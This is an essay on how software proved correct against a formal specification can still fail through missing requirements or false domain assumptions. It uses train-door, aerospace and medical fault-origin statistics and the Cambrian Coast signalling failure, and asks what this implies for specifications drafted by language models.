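# What past requirements failures predict for AI-written formal specifications

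## How software can be proved correct and still be wrong

A formal specification states in mathematical language how a program must behave, so that a machine can check the program against it. Testing covers only some of a program's inputs, while a proof that the program meets its specification covers all of them, which is why engineers have used such proofs on software that controls trains and aircraft. But a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, so if the specification is wrong, a program proved correct will still do the wrong thing. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now draft the specifications as well as the programs.

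This has happened many times. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguished ordinary programming errors from failures in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the result is still a disaster. He traced the second group to requirements that engineers never identified, expressed obscurely, or based on faulty reasoning about the machine's surroundings. These failures, called requirements-rooted failures here, originate in a missing or wrong requirement, specification or assumption rather than in code that departs from one. Whether LLMs will repeat these mistakes depends on what the mistakes are and at which stage of the work they occur.

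### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Jackson starts from the idea that people want things from the world, not from the computer. Someone who presses a lift button wants the lift to come. The computer has no direct access to that person or to the lift's position, but it can switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Jackson therefore separates requirements from specifications. A requirement states what must be true in the world for the system to do its job safely. A specification states how the software must behave at its inputs and outputs so that the requirements hold. The link between them is a set of domain assumptions, which are things the engineers take to be true of the equipment, the surroundings or the users.

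Train doors make a compact example, which comes from van Lamsweerde's lecture slides *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2003). In slightly expanded form it has four statements:

- Requirement: whenever the train is moving, the doors are closed.
- Specification: whenever the speed signal is not zero, the door command is "closed".
- Speed assumption: whenever the train is moving, the speed signal is not zero.
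- Door assumption: whenever the door command is "closed", the doors are closed.

Suppose the train is moving. By the speed assumption, the signal is not zero. By the specification, the command is therefore "closed", and by the door assumption the doors really are closed. The requirement holds. (The slides spell out only the speed assumption. The argument needs the door assumption as well, and its absence from a teaching example gives some idea of how easily such things go unwritten.)

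Jackson worked out the general form of this argument with Pamela Zave, in a series of papers that led to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). With E for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, it is

E, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means "is enough to deduce". Jackson insisted on deduction in the strict sense: R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the world. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is finished. A later restatement by van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds the condition that the statements must be consistent with one another. That matters because contradictory premises allow one to deduce anything at all, including that the train is safe.

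The relation also separates two activities that people often confuse. Verification is checking that the software meets its specification. Validation is checking that meeting the specification gives people what they need, which includes checking whether E is true and whether R was the right thing to ask for. Mathematics helps much more with verification. Jackson attributes this to engineers having built computers to behave like formal systems, so that there is no doubt whether someone pressed a key. The rest of the world has not been built this way, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Validation therefore relies on people who know the field, as the mapping study *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) also found.

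In 1989 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed putting a formal specification between the software and the world, so that programmers could reason about the software without considering the world. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues that the two are inseparable, and gives the example of a radiotherapy system, whose developers have to consider how staff position and restrain the patient. Dijkstra's division of labour is workable for the programmer, but it requires someone else to get E right.

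### Temporal logic and contracts

To prove anything about the door rule, one has to write it in a formal language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977, is a language for statements about sequences of states. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, basic true-or-false statements such as "the door command is closed". Besides "and", "not" and "if... then" (written →), it has operators for time:

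- always P: P holds in this state and every later one.
- eventually P: P holds in this state or some later one.
- next P: P holds in the state right after this one.
- P until Q: Q holds at some point, and P holds in every state before that.

The door specification becomes

always (speed ≠ 0 → doors = closed)

and van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives nearly the same formula. The operators are stricter than the English words. "After departure the doors stay closed until the speed reads zero" sounds harmless, but in LTL "until" also demands that the speed reading does reach zero one day. Van Lamsweerde uses a weaker operator, "unless", that makes no such demand. A person who reads the English sentence would hardly notice the difference.

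A contract is a formal specification of one routine in a program. It consists of a precondition, which must hold before the routine runs, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees afterwards. In van Lamsweerde's example, the preconditions of the routine OpenDoors are that the doors are closed, the measured speed is zero and the train is at a platform. Its postcondition is that the doors are open. Contracts suit the individual pieces of a program, whereas LTL suits rules about how a system behaves over time.

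### The proof and the sliding wheels

Suppose a very simple controller reads the speed signal and the position of the driver's "open" switch many times a second. If the signal is zero and the switch is on, it commands the doors to open. Otherwise, it commands them to close.

The proof has four cases, because the signal is either zero or not and the switch is either on or off. Only one case produces the command "open", and in that case the signal is zero. The controller has no memory, so earlier events cannot change the outcome. So in every state of every possible run, a non-zero signal goes with the command "closed", which is the formula above.

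Suppose the speed signal comes from a sensor that counts wheel turns. The driver brakes hard on wet rails, the wheels lock, and the train slides. The sensor registers no turns, so the signal drops to zero. If the driver already has the switch on, the controller opens the doors while the train is moving. The proof is still valid, because the formula restricts the doors only when the signal is not zero. But the speed assumption was false, so the requirement no longer follows from the specification.

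Van Lamsweerde describes a similar real case. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw on a rainy day in 1993, and the accident may have resulted from an unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. This assumption is false when the tyres ride on a film of water.

Railway engineers have known about sliding wheels for decades. *Transit vehicle door control apparatus*, a 1980s Westinghouse patent by Fruehan, Fennig and Kapadia, describes a system with sensors on six axles, two on each of a vehicle's three wheel assemblies. The doors can open only if at least two of the three assemblies show both axles below a threshold such as three miles per hour. If the system detects a slide, it also waits for a time equal to the last average axle speed before the slide divided by an assumed rate of slowing, for instance two miles per hour per second.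 For a train that starts to slide at 30 miles per hour, the wait is 15 seconds. The design still relies on domain assumptions, because it replaces "turning wheels mean motion" with "a sliding train loses at least two miles per hour each second", which is a better assumption but could still fail on a slippery enough rail.

The assumption that doors are closed once the controls order them closed can also fail. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2019) adopted an investigation report on a metro train that reached about 33 miles per hour with several doors open. After a relay registered motion, the controls ordered the doors to close, but some stayed open for more than eight seconds longer. The local site Greater Greater Washington reported that a false signal had put "All Doors Closed" on the operator's console before the train pulled out. The investigators faulted the operator, so the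 incident was not purely a matter of failed assumptions.

Official rules can refer to a sensor signal instead of the real condition before any programmer is involved. APTA's *Standard for Powered Exterior Side Door System Design for New Passenger Cars* (2011), an American industry standard since superseded, requires that the doors be kept from opening "when motion is detected". Read literally, that permits open doors on a moving train if its motion goes undetected. Another clause, which refers to actual motion, requires that no single failure inside the car or train lead to a door-open command while the train is moving, but wet rails are not a failure inside the train. An engineer or an LLM could translate both clauses faithfully into formulas and still end up with doors that open while the train is sliding.

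### Where errors enter

Before software is proved correct, someone writes down what people need as a requirement. Engineers then choose the signals and assumptions that turn the requirement into a specification, and someone writes the specification as a formula. Finally, a prover (a program that constructs or checks proofs) compares the software with the formula. Errors come in at each step before this comparison.

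| Kind of error | Where it enters | In the train-door example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nobody writes down what must happen in some situation | No rule lets passengers out of a burning car when the speed signal is stuck above zero |
| False assumption about equipment | A device or signal does not behave as the engineers believe | The wheels lock and the signal reads zero on a moving train |
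| Misjudged user or hazard | People act differently from the designers' picture of them, or a danger is worse than the designers thought | Drivers turn the "open" switch on while still braking, to save time |
| Translation error | The formula differs in meaning from the stated requirement | always (doors = closed → speed ≠ 0), with the condition back to front |
| Weak specification | The formula accepts behaviour that the requirement forbids | The contract for closing guarantees one closed door instead of all of them |

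These kinds of failure can combine. Doors open in a slide only if the signal is false and the driver has the switch on early, and designers who considered either condition alone might have judged the risk acceptable. Translation errors and weak specifications also overlap, since a translation error can make a formula too weak. Missing requirements tend to involve rare situations. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025) says that control software misbehaves mostly when sensors or actuators fail or during less common operations, and cites bridges that opened with their barriers still up and flood gates left open at high tide.

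A prover by itself can detect only some of these errors, because it compares only the program with the formula. It reports a problem only when the formula requires something the program does not do. The back-to-front formula in the table, for example, forbids closed doors on a stationary train, so the proof fails at once and someone looks into it. The prover reports no problem when a formula requires too little or when nobody wrote the requirement at all.

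A prover can expose an assumption that nobody stated, but it can't determine whether the assumption is true. Suppose the engineers write the requirement in formal language too, and ask the prover to deduce it from the specification alone. The deduction fails, and a suitable tool will give a counterexample in which a train moves while its signal reads zero. This reveals the sliding-wheel accident before anybody has built the train. Robert Seater, Daniel Jackson and Rohit Gheyi developed a similar technique, which moves a requirement step by step from the world towards the machine and records each assumption along the way as a "breadcrumb". The engineers still have to decide what to do with the counterexample. If they add the speed assumption because they believe it, the deduction succeeds even if the assumption is false. The prover has no information about how drivers behave or how bad a hazard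 is.

### Specifications drafted by language models

Until recently, people wrote formal specifications slowly by hand, and most software had none. LLMs can now draft them in three ways. A model can work from requirement text, as in 3DGen, which turned internet standards into formal specifications for 20 network data formats. A compiler then produced provably correct parsers from those specifications. A model can also work from existing code and write down the properties the code appears to satisfy. Or it can write the specification and the code together, and a prover then checks the code against the specification.

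The source a model uses to write a specification affects which errors are likely. A specification drawn from the simple door controller's code would be a rule about the speed signal, since the code has no other measure of speed. A model that writes the code and the specification together may put the same misunderstanding into both, in which case they agree and the proof succeeds. Requirement text at least gives the model a source other than the program.

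Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the hard part is now capturing what the user meant. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop the repeated number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would ask, or would know from context, but a typical LLM picks the first reading and writes plausible code. A formal specification settles the matter if it is the right one, and Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether it is. He calls this the absence of an "oracle", an independent source of correct answers.

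He proposes two partial measures, both based on example inputs and outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct examples, and complete if it rejects the same inputs paired with corrupted outputs. These measures find flaws that people miss. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements.

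It seems these measures would not have caught the sliding wheels. If the door rule were strengthened so that the command is "open" exactly when the signal is zero and the switch is on, it would accept every correct pair of inputs and outputs and reject every corrupted one, and so score perfectly on both measures. The sliding train would not count as a separate example, because the controller receives the same inputs from it as from a train at a platform.

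TiCoder, an interactive tool that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. It has a related limit, though, because if all the candidates treat the speed signal as correct, they won't produce different outputs for TiCoder to ask about.

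Most of the early results Lahiri surveys are for self-contained functions, as he acknowledges. For a function on lists, the requirement and the specification are almost the same statement, because no physical world lies between them. For train doors, an LLM could capture the user's intent perfectly and the doors could still open while the train is sliding, because intent covers R and the step from R to S but does not make E true. The claim that capturing intent is the bottleneck therefore seems right for ordinary programming but incomplete for safety-critical control.

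An LLM that drafts a specification can reproduce, remove or add each kind of error in the table, judged against what competent engineers would have written from the same documents. It would reproduce an error if it wrote the door rule in terms of the speed signal and stopped there. It could remove that error by stating the speed assumption and warning that locked wheels break it. A model may well have learned about this problem in training, because patents and accident reports about sliding wheels are public. It could also add an error that the engineers would not have made, such as writing "until" where the requirement only supports "unless". A single draft can combine these, for example by warning about the wheels but writing the formula backwards.

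## What the fault-origin statistics count

Counts of where software failures begin should show how common each of these kinds of error is. Some analysts have traced each failure to a fault origin, the stage of development or operation where the mistake arose, and reported the share for each stage. Their results differ widely. Requirements account for 4% of the faults in a well-known count of medical device recalls, while specification accounts for 44% of the failures in a British count of industrial incidents. In a NASA count, 40% of the incidents involved code that nobody had written. Most of the gap seems to come from which failures the analysts counted and how far back they looked for a cause, and probably not from a tenfold difference between industries in how well engineers write specifications.

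The oldest of these datasets, from Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), contains 387 errors that engineers discovered while testing the software of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, collected accidents and close calls instead. The first version of her dataset, in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), covered 47 incidents, and a later one, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55.

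Wallace and Kuhn sorted 342 medical device recalls by type of fault in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (1999) and published a shorter account as *Lessons from 342 Medical Device Failures*. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers a far larger set. The 44% figure comes from *Out of control* (2003), in which the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed failures of industrial control systems.

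| Count | What it covers | How the analysts assigned a cause | Result for requirements, specification or missing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz | 387 errors from spacecraft testing, 209 of them safety-related | Three steps back from each error | Missing requirements in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements |
| Wallace and Kuhn | 342 medical device recalls, 1983 to 1997 | Best fit to a short description | 4% requirements, 3% omission |
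| Chen and colleagues | 9,639 software-related recalls | Root-cause label in the regulator's database | No label for requirements |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents, from 1995 or earlier | One primary cause for each | 44% specification |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly aerospace, 1962 to 2023 | Yes-or-no questions, in hindsight | 40% absent code |

There seems to be no sound count of this kind for rail. Investigators have published reports on many individual accidents, but nobody appears to have sorted a defined set of rail software failures by origin.

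### How many times the analyst asks why

Lutz traced each error back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the way people worked that made the mistake likely. For the sliding train, the fault is that the controller opens the doors at the wrong moment. The mistake is that a programmer thought a zero speed signal meant the train was stationary. The flaw might be that sensor specialists knew about locked wheels and never told the programmers. The same accident is therefore a logic error at the first step and a requirements problem at the third.

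Of the 387 errors, 209 were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been serious or catastrophic: 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. At the first step these look like ordinary bugs. The largest group consists of behavioural faults, in which a function exists but does not do what the requirements ask. They make up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The others are:

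- operating faults, in which a necessary operation is absent, often a check that incoming data are reasonable;
- conditional faults, nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit;
- interface faults, in which the software interacts wrongly with other parts of the system.

At the second step, Lutz traced interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between the developers and other teams, often the systems engineers. For the other three kinds, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. At the third step, Lutz found that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort.

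A prover can reveal that a programmer misread a requirement if whoever wrote the formula read it correctly, but it can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. On these figures, proof could have caught at most a little over half of the recognition errors.

*Is Software Broken?* (2009), an article in NASA's magazine *ASK*, describes a later review with similar results. Most of the 130 root causes reviewed came from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding. The article also warns against counting every software change as a software fault. Late in a project, software is usually the only thing engineers can still change, so they use it to fix hardware problems too.

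Wallace and Kuhn had to stop at the first step because they worked from the recall database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gives a short description of each problem and its cause, and they could not question the manufacturers. They identified the type of fault in 342 of 383 software recalls. Of those, 43% were logic faults and 24% were calculation faults. Requirements faults made up 4%, or about 14 recalls. Omissions, in which the finished product lacks a necessary function or its instructions, made up another 3%, or about 10. Nine other classes, such as timing and initialization, made up the rest.

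Wallace and Kuhn often had trouble classifying failures in which a device malfunctioned when two events happened at once, each at the limit of its range. The requirements might have omitted that combination, the design might have mishandled it, or the code might have been wrong. The failure descriptions usually did not show which, and they assigned most such cases to logic. They acknowledged this and noted that it is hard to fit old failure descriptions into a published classification.

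Two of the logic faults they describe show how this affects the numbers. One device defaulted to "off" when power returned, which gave its operator false information. A monitor failed to sound its alarm at the set levels when a second cartridge detected an artifact in the signal. Either could be a coding error, but both look at least as much like cases where nobody had specified the right behaviour.

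Wallace and Kuhn also acknowledged that omission, logic and calculation faults may begin in the requirements. The requirements share is 4% if none of their faults of these types did, and 74% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, and the data don't show where the true share falls between them. The 4% measures how often a recall record explicitly described a requirements problem, and manufacturers had little reason to describe one.

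A larger dataset does not help if its categories leave requirements out. Chen and colleagues found 9,639 software-related recalls among 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale. The database has 42 root-cause categories, none of which refers to requirements. The most common in the software group are "software design" (3,103 recalls, or 32%), "device design" (15%) and "other" (12%). An infusion pump whose code departs from a good specification and one whose code follows a dangerous specification would presumably both appear under "software design".

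The group is also loosely defined. The FDA database has no filter for software problems, so Chen and colleagues searched for the word "software" in fields such as the device name, the product description and the reason for the recall. Only 39% of these recalls have one of the six root causes that refer to software. The rest include 775 recalls for faulty materials or components and seven for mixed-up labels. The root causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations, which the FDA reviews. Because of these limits, the 9,639 recalls contain less information about specifications than Lutz's 209 errors, though the limits are not a flaw for the researchers' purpose of comparing devices that use AI with other devices.

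### Which failures reach the count

Two analysts can count the same project's errors correctly and report very different shares for specification, depending on whether they count errors found in testing or errors revealed by accidents. Suppose a project contains 80 coding errors and 20 specification errors (the numbers are invented). Testers compare the program with its specification, so they find nearly all the coding errors, say 76. They notice only 5 of the specification errors, because a program that follows a wrong specification passes its tests. An analyst who counts what the testers found will report that specification accounts for 5 of 81 errors, or 6%. An analyst who waits for accidents can draw only on the remaining 4 coding errors and 15 specification errors, and may report 79%.

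Engineers found Lutz's errors during integration and system testing, when the software runs together with other software and the rest of the spacecraft. Programmers normally test the individual pieces of a program before then, so they would already have removed many simple coding errors. This may be one reason requirements account for such a large share of the errors Lutz counted.

Severity has a similar effect. Lutz provides the best evidence for this in any of these datasets, because the safety-related errors and the other errors came from the same projects and went through the same analysis. The safety-related errors tended to originate earlier, in inadequate requirements, while the others more often came from the design phase. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to be involved in safety-related functional faults as in other functional faults. Of the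 conditional faults, which are wrong limits or conditions, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all 387 errors.

So a count of serious accidents should show more requirements problems than a count of minor ones, even if the engineers are equally good. The recalls that Wallace and Kuhn studied caused no deaths or serious injuries. Of Prokop's 55 incidents, 35 ended in death, injury, or the loss or early end of a mission. This difference in severity would separate the two results somewhat, even without any other difference between medicine and spaceflight.

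The British figures depend on a different kind of selection. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the full breakdown of primary causes in the 34 incidents. Specification accounts for 44%, changes made after the system was in service for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. HSE summarised 22 of the incidents and described the other 12 in full, including fatal crushing, amputation, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list. The incidents are failures of control systems in general, so some may not have involved software.

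HSE did not draw these incidents at random. It says the booklet is meant to raise awareness through case studies of obvious defects that could have been prevented. An inadequate specification suits that purpose better than an obscure coding slip or a failure that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, sampling error alone would leave the true share uncertain, between about 29% and 61%.

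The age of the data is also easy to miss, because the 2003 edition keeps the incident analysis from the 1995 first edition unchanged. The 44% therefore describes control systems that failed more than thirty years ago. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024), a trade article, still ranks the booklet among the most cited publications on functional safety.

Some causes were never investigated. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared spacecraft accidents and found that in several official reports, investigators blamed the software but had never examined how its developers came to make the error. If an investigation ends at "software error", a later analyst has to guess whether the specification was wrong or leave the accident out, and either choice shifts the percentages.

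Even the share of failures that involve software at all is uncertain. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024), a review, lists estimates from 3% to 33%, with most near 10%. Companies and secretive governments withhold information, analysts don't share a classification, and many did not record why they counted an accident as a software failure. The review cites Newman's observation that systems engineers tend to find causes in systems engineering and metallurgists in metallurgy. It also cites MacKenzie, who found that poor interaction between people and computers caused more deaths than software design faults, by a ratio of 90 to 3. A confusing screen that follows its specification could be counted in either category.

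### Looking for absent code in hindsight

The 40% in Prokop's later paper comes from a single question about each incident: could adding some code have averted the problem? NASA assessment teams went through the incidents and answered yes for 22 of the 55. They asked several other questions as well:

- Did the software produce wrong output, or did it stop? Wrong output in 47 incidents (85%), silence in eight.
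- Where did the error originate? In code or logic in 32 incidents (58%), in stored data in nine, in sensor input in eight and in operator commands in six.
- Was it a matter of programming or computer science in the traditional sense? Yes in ten.
- Was it an "unknown-unknown", which the project could not reasonably have discovered in advance? Yes in nine (16%), all of them among the 22 with absent code.

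The paper puts programming errors at 16% in the abstract and 18% in the results. The incident table supports the second figure, since it attributes ten of 55 incidents to programming errors. None of the incidents came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. That is mildly reassuring for formal proof, which often covers only the source code and relies on a compiler to translate it correctly into machine code.

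The 40% of incidents attributed to absent code and the 18% attributed to programming errors overlap and do not cover every incident. One incident, a 2020 outage at Amazon's cloud service, belongs to both groups, and 24 belong to neither. Half of those 24 originated in wrong data or operator commands, like the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter through a mix-up of metric and imperial units. Another eleven originated in existing code or logic that did the wrong thing but that the teams did not consider bad programming. Some of these 24 incidents could also involve requirements problems, so the two percentages do not establish that specification problems outnumber coding problems by two to one.

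Prokop did not set out to measure fault origins and left the root causes for later study. She remarked that in all 55 cases the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to do. She also doubted that missing code amounts to a missing requirement. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment lost navigation and communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for the date line, but Prokop thinks that requirements in practice are never that detailed and that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error.

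The answer matters more if a prover will use the requirements. A test pilot can fly across the date line even if nobody thought of it as a special case, but a prover checks only the formulas it receives. A general formula, such as "the aircraft always has a valid position", could have covered the date line, but only if the model of the aircraft's surroundings included that line.

The absent-code category also mixes two kinds of error that call for different remedies. In seven of the 22 incidents, the coders placed the origin in sensor input. These include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 Qantas flight on which false sensor readings led the flight controls to pitch the aircraft down. Such a case can be described as a missing requirement to cope with bad data or as a false assumption that the data would be good. An LLM might avoid the missing requirement by asking what should happen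 when a sensor fails, but to avoid the false assumption it would have to know, or find out, how that particular sensor fails.

Two famous cases show how much judgement the coding involves. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a number overflowed in its guidance software, and Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software wrongly registered a sensor signal during descent as touchdown. The teams coded the Mars Polar Lander fault as absent code, but not the Ariane 5 fault. Yet Prokop's table describes the Ariane fault as an "unprotected overflow", and protection against an overflow is code that someone could have added. The table also attributes the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 to an "erroneous unchecked uplinked command" without coding it as absent code, although a check on the command would have been code too.

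Recoding Ariane 5 and Phobos 1 would raise the total from 22 to 24, or 44%. Recoding Mars Polar Lander the other way, as existing logic that misread a signal, would lower it to 21, or 38%. These shifts are small. A more serious problem is that in hindsight one can think of a line of code that would have prevented almost any accident, so the total depends on how hard the coders tried to think of one. Prokop rightly calls the answers subjective. The label "unknown-unknown" is even more debatable. The teams gave it to the 737 MAX, although an aircraft maker could foresee a faulty sensor.

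The percentages have also changed as the collection has grown. In the version with 47 incidents, Prokop gave 30% for absent code in the abstract and 36% in the results. The table lists 17 such incidents, which supports 36%. She then added eight incidents, five of which the teams coded as absent code, and the share rose to 40%. Four of those five are from 2019 or later. Missing behaviour could be becoming more common, but with so few cases the rise could easily be due to chance or to a change in which incidents enter the public record.

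### If proof removes the coding faults

These counts all exclude the systems that worked. They give the share of failures with a certain origin, but not how often a specification fails per system built or per hour of use, so they are a poor guide to what proof or LLMs would change.

The HSE incidents make a convenient example. The published percentages correspond to these numbers out of 34:

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share | Share without design and implementation |
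|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% | 52% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% | 24% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% | none |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% | 17% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% | 7% |

Suppose formal proof had prevented all five failures that began in design and implementation. This assumption is generous, because some may have been hardware faults, which a proof about software would not have prevented. Specification would then account for 15 of the remaining 29 incidents, or 52%. Its share would be eight points higher, which makes specifications look worse, even though there would be five fewer incidents and the same number of specification failures.

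If LLMs drafted the specifications and prevented five of the 15 specification failures, ten of the remaining 24 failures, or 42%, would still begin in the specification. That is almost the same as the original 44%, even though a third of the specification failures are gone. If the drafts instead caused two extra failures, specification would account for 17 of 31, or 55%, which is only three points more than with proof alone. So a future report that most failures of AI-written, formally verified software begin in the specification would not be evidence that LLMs write bad specifications. We should expect this result even if they write slightly better ones than people do. Finding out would require comparing how often human-written and LLM-written specifications fail on similar systems, which none of these datasets allows.

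The best-known evidence that proof can remove coding faults so completely is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Matra Transport, which supplied its control system, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method first write an abstract model of what the software must do, then add detail in stages until a tool can translate it into program code. At each stage they prove that the more detailed version still satisfies the previous one.

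The project was large for its time, with models of about 115,000 lines and a resulting program of about 86,000 lines of Ada. The engineers had to prove about 27,800 proof obligations, the individual statements that must hold for the refinement to be correct. Software tools proved more than nine-tenths of these automatically, and people guided the proofs of the rest. Matra dropped the usual tests of individual program units. The developers reported finding no bugs in the proved software, either in later functional and on-site tests or once the trains were carrying passengers.

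Line 14 supports the step in the arithmetic that seemed most optimistic, the removal of all the coding faults. It is also the extreme case of the effect on the shares. If the code matches the model exactly, any failure that begins in this software must come from the model, from its assumptions about the trains and track, or from the data and tools around it. Specification and assumptions would account for nearly 100% of such failures, whether there were twenty or one.

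The clean test results are also some evidence that the model was good. The later functional tests ran the whole software, so they could have exposed a serious mistake in the model, to the extent that the testers worked from the original requirements and not from the model. They would still miss a situation that appeared in neither the requirements nor the model. Assumptions are also easier to get right on a new metro line, where the trains run on their own track, mostly in tunnels, and the same organisations control the vehicles, the signalling and the operating rules. Finally, this is a single project described by its own developers, and people rarely publish accounts of formal developments that go badly.

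Specialists in train control wrote the abstract model. The proofs showed only that the Ada code agreed with it, so the quality of the model depended on those specialists and on the people who reviewed and tested their work. If an LLM drafts the model instead, the proofs will be just as valid, but Line 14's good record is no longer much evidence that the trains will be safe.

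## Missing requirements for unusual conditions

A formal model covers only the situations its authors thought of. Engineers rarely forget to specify normal operation, because customers ask for it and everyone can picture it. They more easily forget states the system seldom enters, such as a restart, a reduced mode of operation, or the period after a part has failed unnoticed. If nobody writes down what must happen in those states, the programmers decide, often without realising it.

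Missing requirements are hard to find because most checks, including tests, start from the written requirements. In a traceability check, for example, reviewers confirm that each requirement leads to a part of the design and to at least one test. A document that never mentions restarts can pass, because reviewers check only the requirements it contains. Some of the 40% of incidents that Prokop's teams attributed to absent code may have begun with a missing requirement.

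### The Cambrian Coast line

On the morning of 20 October 2017, trains in Wales ran without the temporary speed limits that protected people at seven level crossings. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes in detail the failure and the checks that missed it.

The line has no trackside signals. The radio block centre, a computer at the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train permission to move along a stretch of line and the maximum speed. The speed appears on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal of a separate system, GEST. The GEST server passes each restriction to the radio block centre, and the terminal displays it as a pair of flags on a map of the line.

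The radio block centre lost its temporary speed limits whenever it restarted, because it kept only the permanent ones in memory that survives a restart. GEST therefore had to send the temporary limits again each time. The software restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to conflicts it could not resolve.

The failure unfolded over about 17 hours:

- **19 October, just after 23:00.** A train requested a stretch of line that the system had already given to another train. The radio block centre restarted, and GEST did not resend the restrictions.
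- **23:19.** The signallers' terminal showed every restriction in place, so they resumed normal working. The last three trains of the day finished their journeys.
- **20 October, from 07:17.** Three trains passed over the affected line, and their drivers reported nothing wrong.
- **About 10:02.** A fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction had been there since 2014, to give people at a crossing enough warning of a train. The driver then reported a fault with the cab display.
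- **15:50.** Normal operation resumed, after staff had deleted a database, typed the restrictions in again and sent out a test train.

RAIB traced the failure to a single thread, a part of a program that runs alongside other parts. This "Operation thread" carried restrictions from the GEST server towards the radio block centre and information back from the centre to the signallers' screen. It had probably stopped earlier, when the server reset and the thread encountered a corrupted database entry. No alarm sounded because the threads on either side of it kept confirming twice a second that their own links worked.

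At first the stopped thread did no harm, because the radio block centre still had the restrictions in its memory. That state could have lasted for up to three weeks, since the restrictions had loaded correctly after a restart on 27 September. Then the next restart erased them. (RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupt, because staff deleted it while restoring the service. But when engineers stopped the thread in a laboratory, they reproduced the failure, and they found no other fault that matched.)

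Before letting trains move, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list. A green flag was supposed to mean that the radio block centre had the data the signallers had entered. On the night of the restart, all the flags were green. The software should have disabled the button for resuming service if the data disagreed, but the button was active. One small clue was that the flags, which disappear during a restart and normally come back one by one, would have come back all at once because the thread had stopped. Another was an "unknown exception" message, which would have appeared earlier, when the thread stopped, on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned such messages.

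### How the checks missed it

Railway standards rate the reliability of safety functions on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Speed restrictions needed level 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to level 2. Its designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. For that to work, the screen had to receive its information by a route independent of the one used to send the restrictions. RAIB found no statement of this in either the system requirements or the software requirements. Engineers in France had prepared the software requirements, and RAIB thinks the team in Spain that wrote the software probably did not know that the two routes had to be separate.

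Ansaldo's hazard analysis did include a safety requirement that the terminal's data "shall always be consistent" with the data from the radio block centre. The requirement was linked to test 27 in the validation report, so a traceability check would have found that it had a test. But test 27 could not establish that the screen would stay correct, or that signallers would be warned, if part of the software failed. Ansaldo could not produce any written analysis of that possibility either.

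The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came closer to finding the problem. It commented that it had seen no full independent assessment of GEST, and gave the comment its most serious rating. Ansaldo responded with a review by the French railway SNCF, which was buying the same product for a new high-speed line. Lloyd's Register accepted the review and closed the comment.

But the French design was still changing. French signallers had no GEST terminal, so after each restart they would have needed track maintenance staff to check the restrictions. To avoid that inconvenience, the project moved the temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which also happened to remove the danger. The Welsh line kept the older design, along with a safety argument that relied on the French project. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales later, but considered it unnecessary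 because the signallers checked the screen.

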